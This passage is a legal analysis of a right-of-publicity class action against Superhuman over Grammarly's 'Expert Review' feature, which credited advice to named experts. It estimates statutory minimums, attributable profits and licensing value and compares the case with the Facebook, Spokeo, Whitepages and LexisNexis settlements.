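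Superhuman might also argue that most of these names had no commercial value. Facebook made a similar argument in *Fraley v. Facebook*, a suit over "Sponsored Stories", which turned users' "likes" into advertisements shown to their friends. In 2011 Judge Lucy Koh let the users' section 3344 claim proceed although they weren't celebrities. Facebook's own executives had said that a recommendation from a friend was far more persuasive than an ordinary advertisement, so the users' names had value to the company. Angwin can make a similar argument from Grammarly's promise that the tool felt like having "trusted expert reviewers" at one's side.

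### The $5 million figure and the $750 minimum

The $5 million figure is the threshold for bringing a class action like Angwin's in federal court, not the amount she is asking for. Romer-Friedman told the BBC that the real figure would depend on what Superhuman earned from the tool.

Under Section 3344, a successful plaintiff receives $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater. Orrick used the same $750 figure for the Californians in the Spokeo case. If Angwin's class has 500 members, the minimum awards would total $375,000. The class would need 6,667 members for the minimum awards alone to exceed $5 million, and her lawyers claim only "at least hundreds".

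The minimum also doesn't increase with each use of a name. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had put a man's name on about 14,000 certificates of authenticity without his permission. He wanted $750 for each one, or more than $10 million in total. A California appeals court allowed him a single award of $750.

New York's statute sets no minimum award. It provides damages for "any injuries sustained", and a jury can add exemplary damages if the company knowingly broke the law. If New York's domicile rule removes Angwin's California claims, she would lose California's $750 minimum. Her second ground for being in federal court also looks ambitious, because she values her own dispute at more than $75,000, a hundred times that minimum. She must be counting on substantial losses, profits or exemplary damages.

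### How much Expert Review earned

California's statute also entitles a successful plaintiff to the profits "attributable to the use" of her name, on top of the minimum. She has to prove only the gross revenue from that use, and the company must then prove its costs. New York's section 51 doesn't mention the defendant's profits. Angwin could seek those profits through her claim for unjust enrichment, but that claim will probably fail if New York law governs it. The larger sums Romer-Friedman has in mind therefore depend heavily on California law.

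Grammarly Pro costs $12 a month. Someone who subscribed for the nearly seven months that Expert Review was available would have paid about $84, which also covered Pro's other tools. If a judge counted a dozen tools and divided the price equally among them, Expert Review would account for $7 per subscriber. On top of 500 minimum awards, it would take about 660,000 such subscribers to bring the total to $5 million.

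Superhuman's total revenue provides another check on the figure. At $700 million a year, the company would have taken in about $393 million while Expert Review was available. The feature would have to account for roughly 1.2% of that to bring the total to $5 million, which sounds possible for a company with dozens of features. But the calculation uses revenue before costs, and it credits everything the tool earned to the experts' names, even though the same software would have had some value without them.

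An equal division is also generous to Angwin. Superhuman would presumably want to divide the subscription price by how much customers used each tool, which would leave very little for Expert Review. Angwin could reply that a feature can attract customers who hardly use it. That argument is weaker if Superhuman barely advertised the feature, and her lawyers have identified no advertisement that named an expert.

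The company may also have used the names for only part of the time the feature existed. According to BusinessGhana, Expert Review seems to have launched without the famous names, which the company added later. The gap can't have been long, since Barker saw advice credited to Dewey in October 2025.

The most useful evidence would be a record of customers who saw an expert's name on a free account and then paid for Pro. The Spokeo plaintiffs relied on evidence of this kind, and Superhuman could presumably identify these customers by comparing its logs with its billing records. Even a modest number of upgrades would give Angwin a firmer basis for recovery than an arbitrary share of every subscription. If there were almost none, Superhuman would have good evidence that the names earned it little.

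### What a name might cost

What companies offer experts who agree to take part could help a court estimate the lost fee. GPTZero, for example, offered *PC Gamer* editor Fenlon $2,000. At that rate, 500 experts would have cost Superhuman $1 million.

It is a rough guide. GPTZero wanted some of Fenlon's time as well as his name, so the name alone might be worth less. But he turned the offer down, writing that helping to make his profession obsolete was surely worth "more than a month's rent", which suggests that his price was higher or that he wouldn't have sold at all. GPTZero told him that three experts had already signed on, including Greg Altman, an Emmy-nominated television producer whose reviewer would critique comedy sketches. Fenlon didn't know what Altman received.

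A second comparison is with Superhuman's own store, which Mehrotra told The Verge has a "70 / 30 revenue split" for people who build agents. He didn't say who gets the 70%, but in similar stores it usually goes to the developer. If Expert Review had earned $1 million and Superhuman had shared 70% of it equally among 500 experts, each would have received $1,400. If it had earned $100,000, each would have received $140, well under California's minimum. Superhuman could argue for a smaller share because, unlike the experts who build their own agents for its store, those in Expert Review did no work. Angwin might answer that the people in the store chose to take part.

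### Settlements in similar cases

In July 2026 Spokeo agreed to pay $10 million to settle the case in which Orrick had certified two classes. NetForLawyers' *Spokeo's $10 Million Settlement* (2026) reports that those classes had about 275,000 members. The deal also covers people in seven other states, with a separate fund for each of the nine states. Where practicable, unclaimed money goes to the members who filed claims, not back to Spokeo.

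On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers at Duane Morris, which defends companies in class actions, Justin Donoho says certification was important in the case because it greatly raised the stakes. He says that if 10% of those eligible file claims, each might get between tens of dollars and over $1,000, depending on the state. Spokeo would also have to remove people's full names and home addresses from certain payment pages within 30 days of final approval.

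Fraley's case against Facebook ended in a $20 million settlement in 2013, which paid $15 to each person who filed a valid claim. Bloomberg Law's *Whitepages $4 Million Privacy Settlement Gains Initial Approval* (2022) reports that the directory company Whitepages agreed to pay $4 million in a similar case over its advertising. The averages below divide each settlement by the number of people in the class, before lawyers' fees. Those who filed claims could get much more than the average because most class members never file.

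| Company | Settlement | People covered | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $20 million | About 150 million | 13 cents |
| Whitepages | $4 million | About 49,000 | $82 |
| Spokeo | $10 million | At least 275,000 | $36 or less |

It is hard to predict a settlement over Expert Review from any of these sums. Spokeo faced minimum awards of at least $206 million for the certified classes alone, so settling for $10 million was cheap by comparison. Superhuman faces perhaps $375,000 in minimum awards and could easily spend more than that on lawyers. But Angwin's class is small enough that a settlement could pay each person a meaningful amount. Even $2,000 each would cost Superhuman only a tenth of what Spokeo agreed to pay.

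Section 3344 makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which gives both sides another reason to settle. Those fees can exceed what the class receives. In March 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement in which LexisNexis agreed to stop using Illinois residents' data to market free trials, according to Bloomberg Law's *LexisNexis’s Right-of-Publicity Settlement Wins Final Court Nod* (2026). *Final Approval Granted For Injunctive Settlement In PII Free Trial Case* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, evidently describes the same deal. It lists $2,500 for each of two class representatives and $492,500 in legal fees and costs, but mentions no payment to other members. A promise to stop would be worth less to Angwin's class, because Superhuman has already withdrawn the tool.
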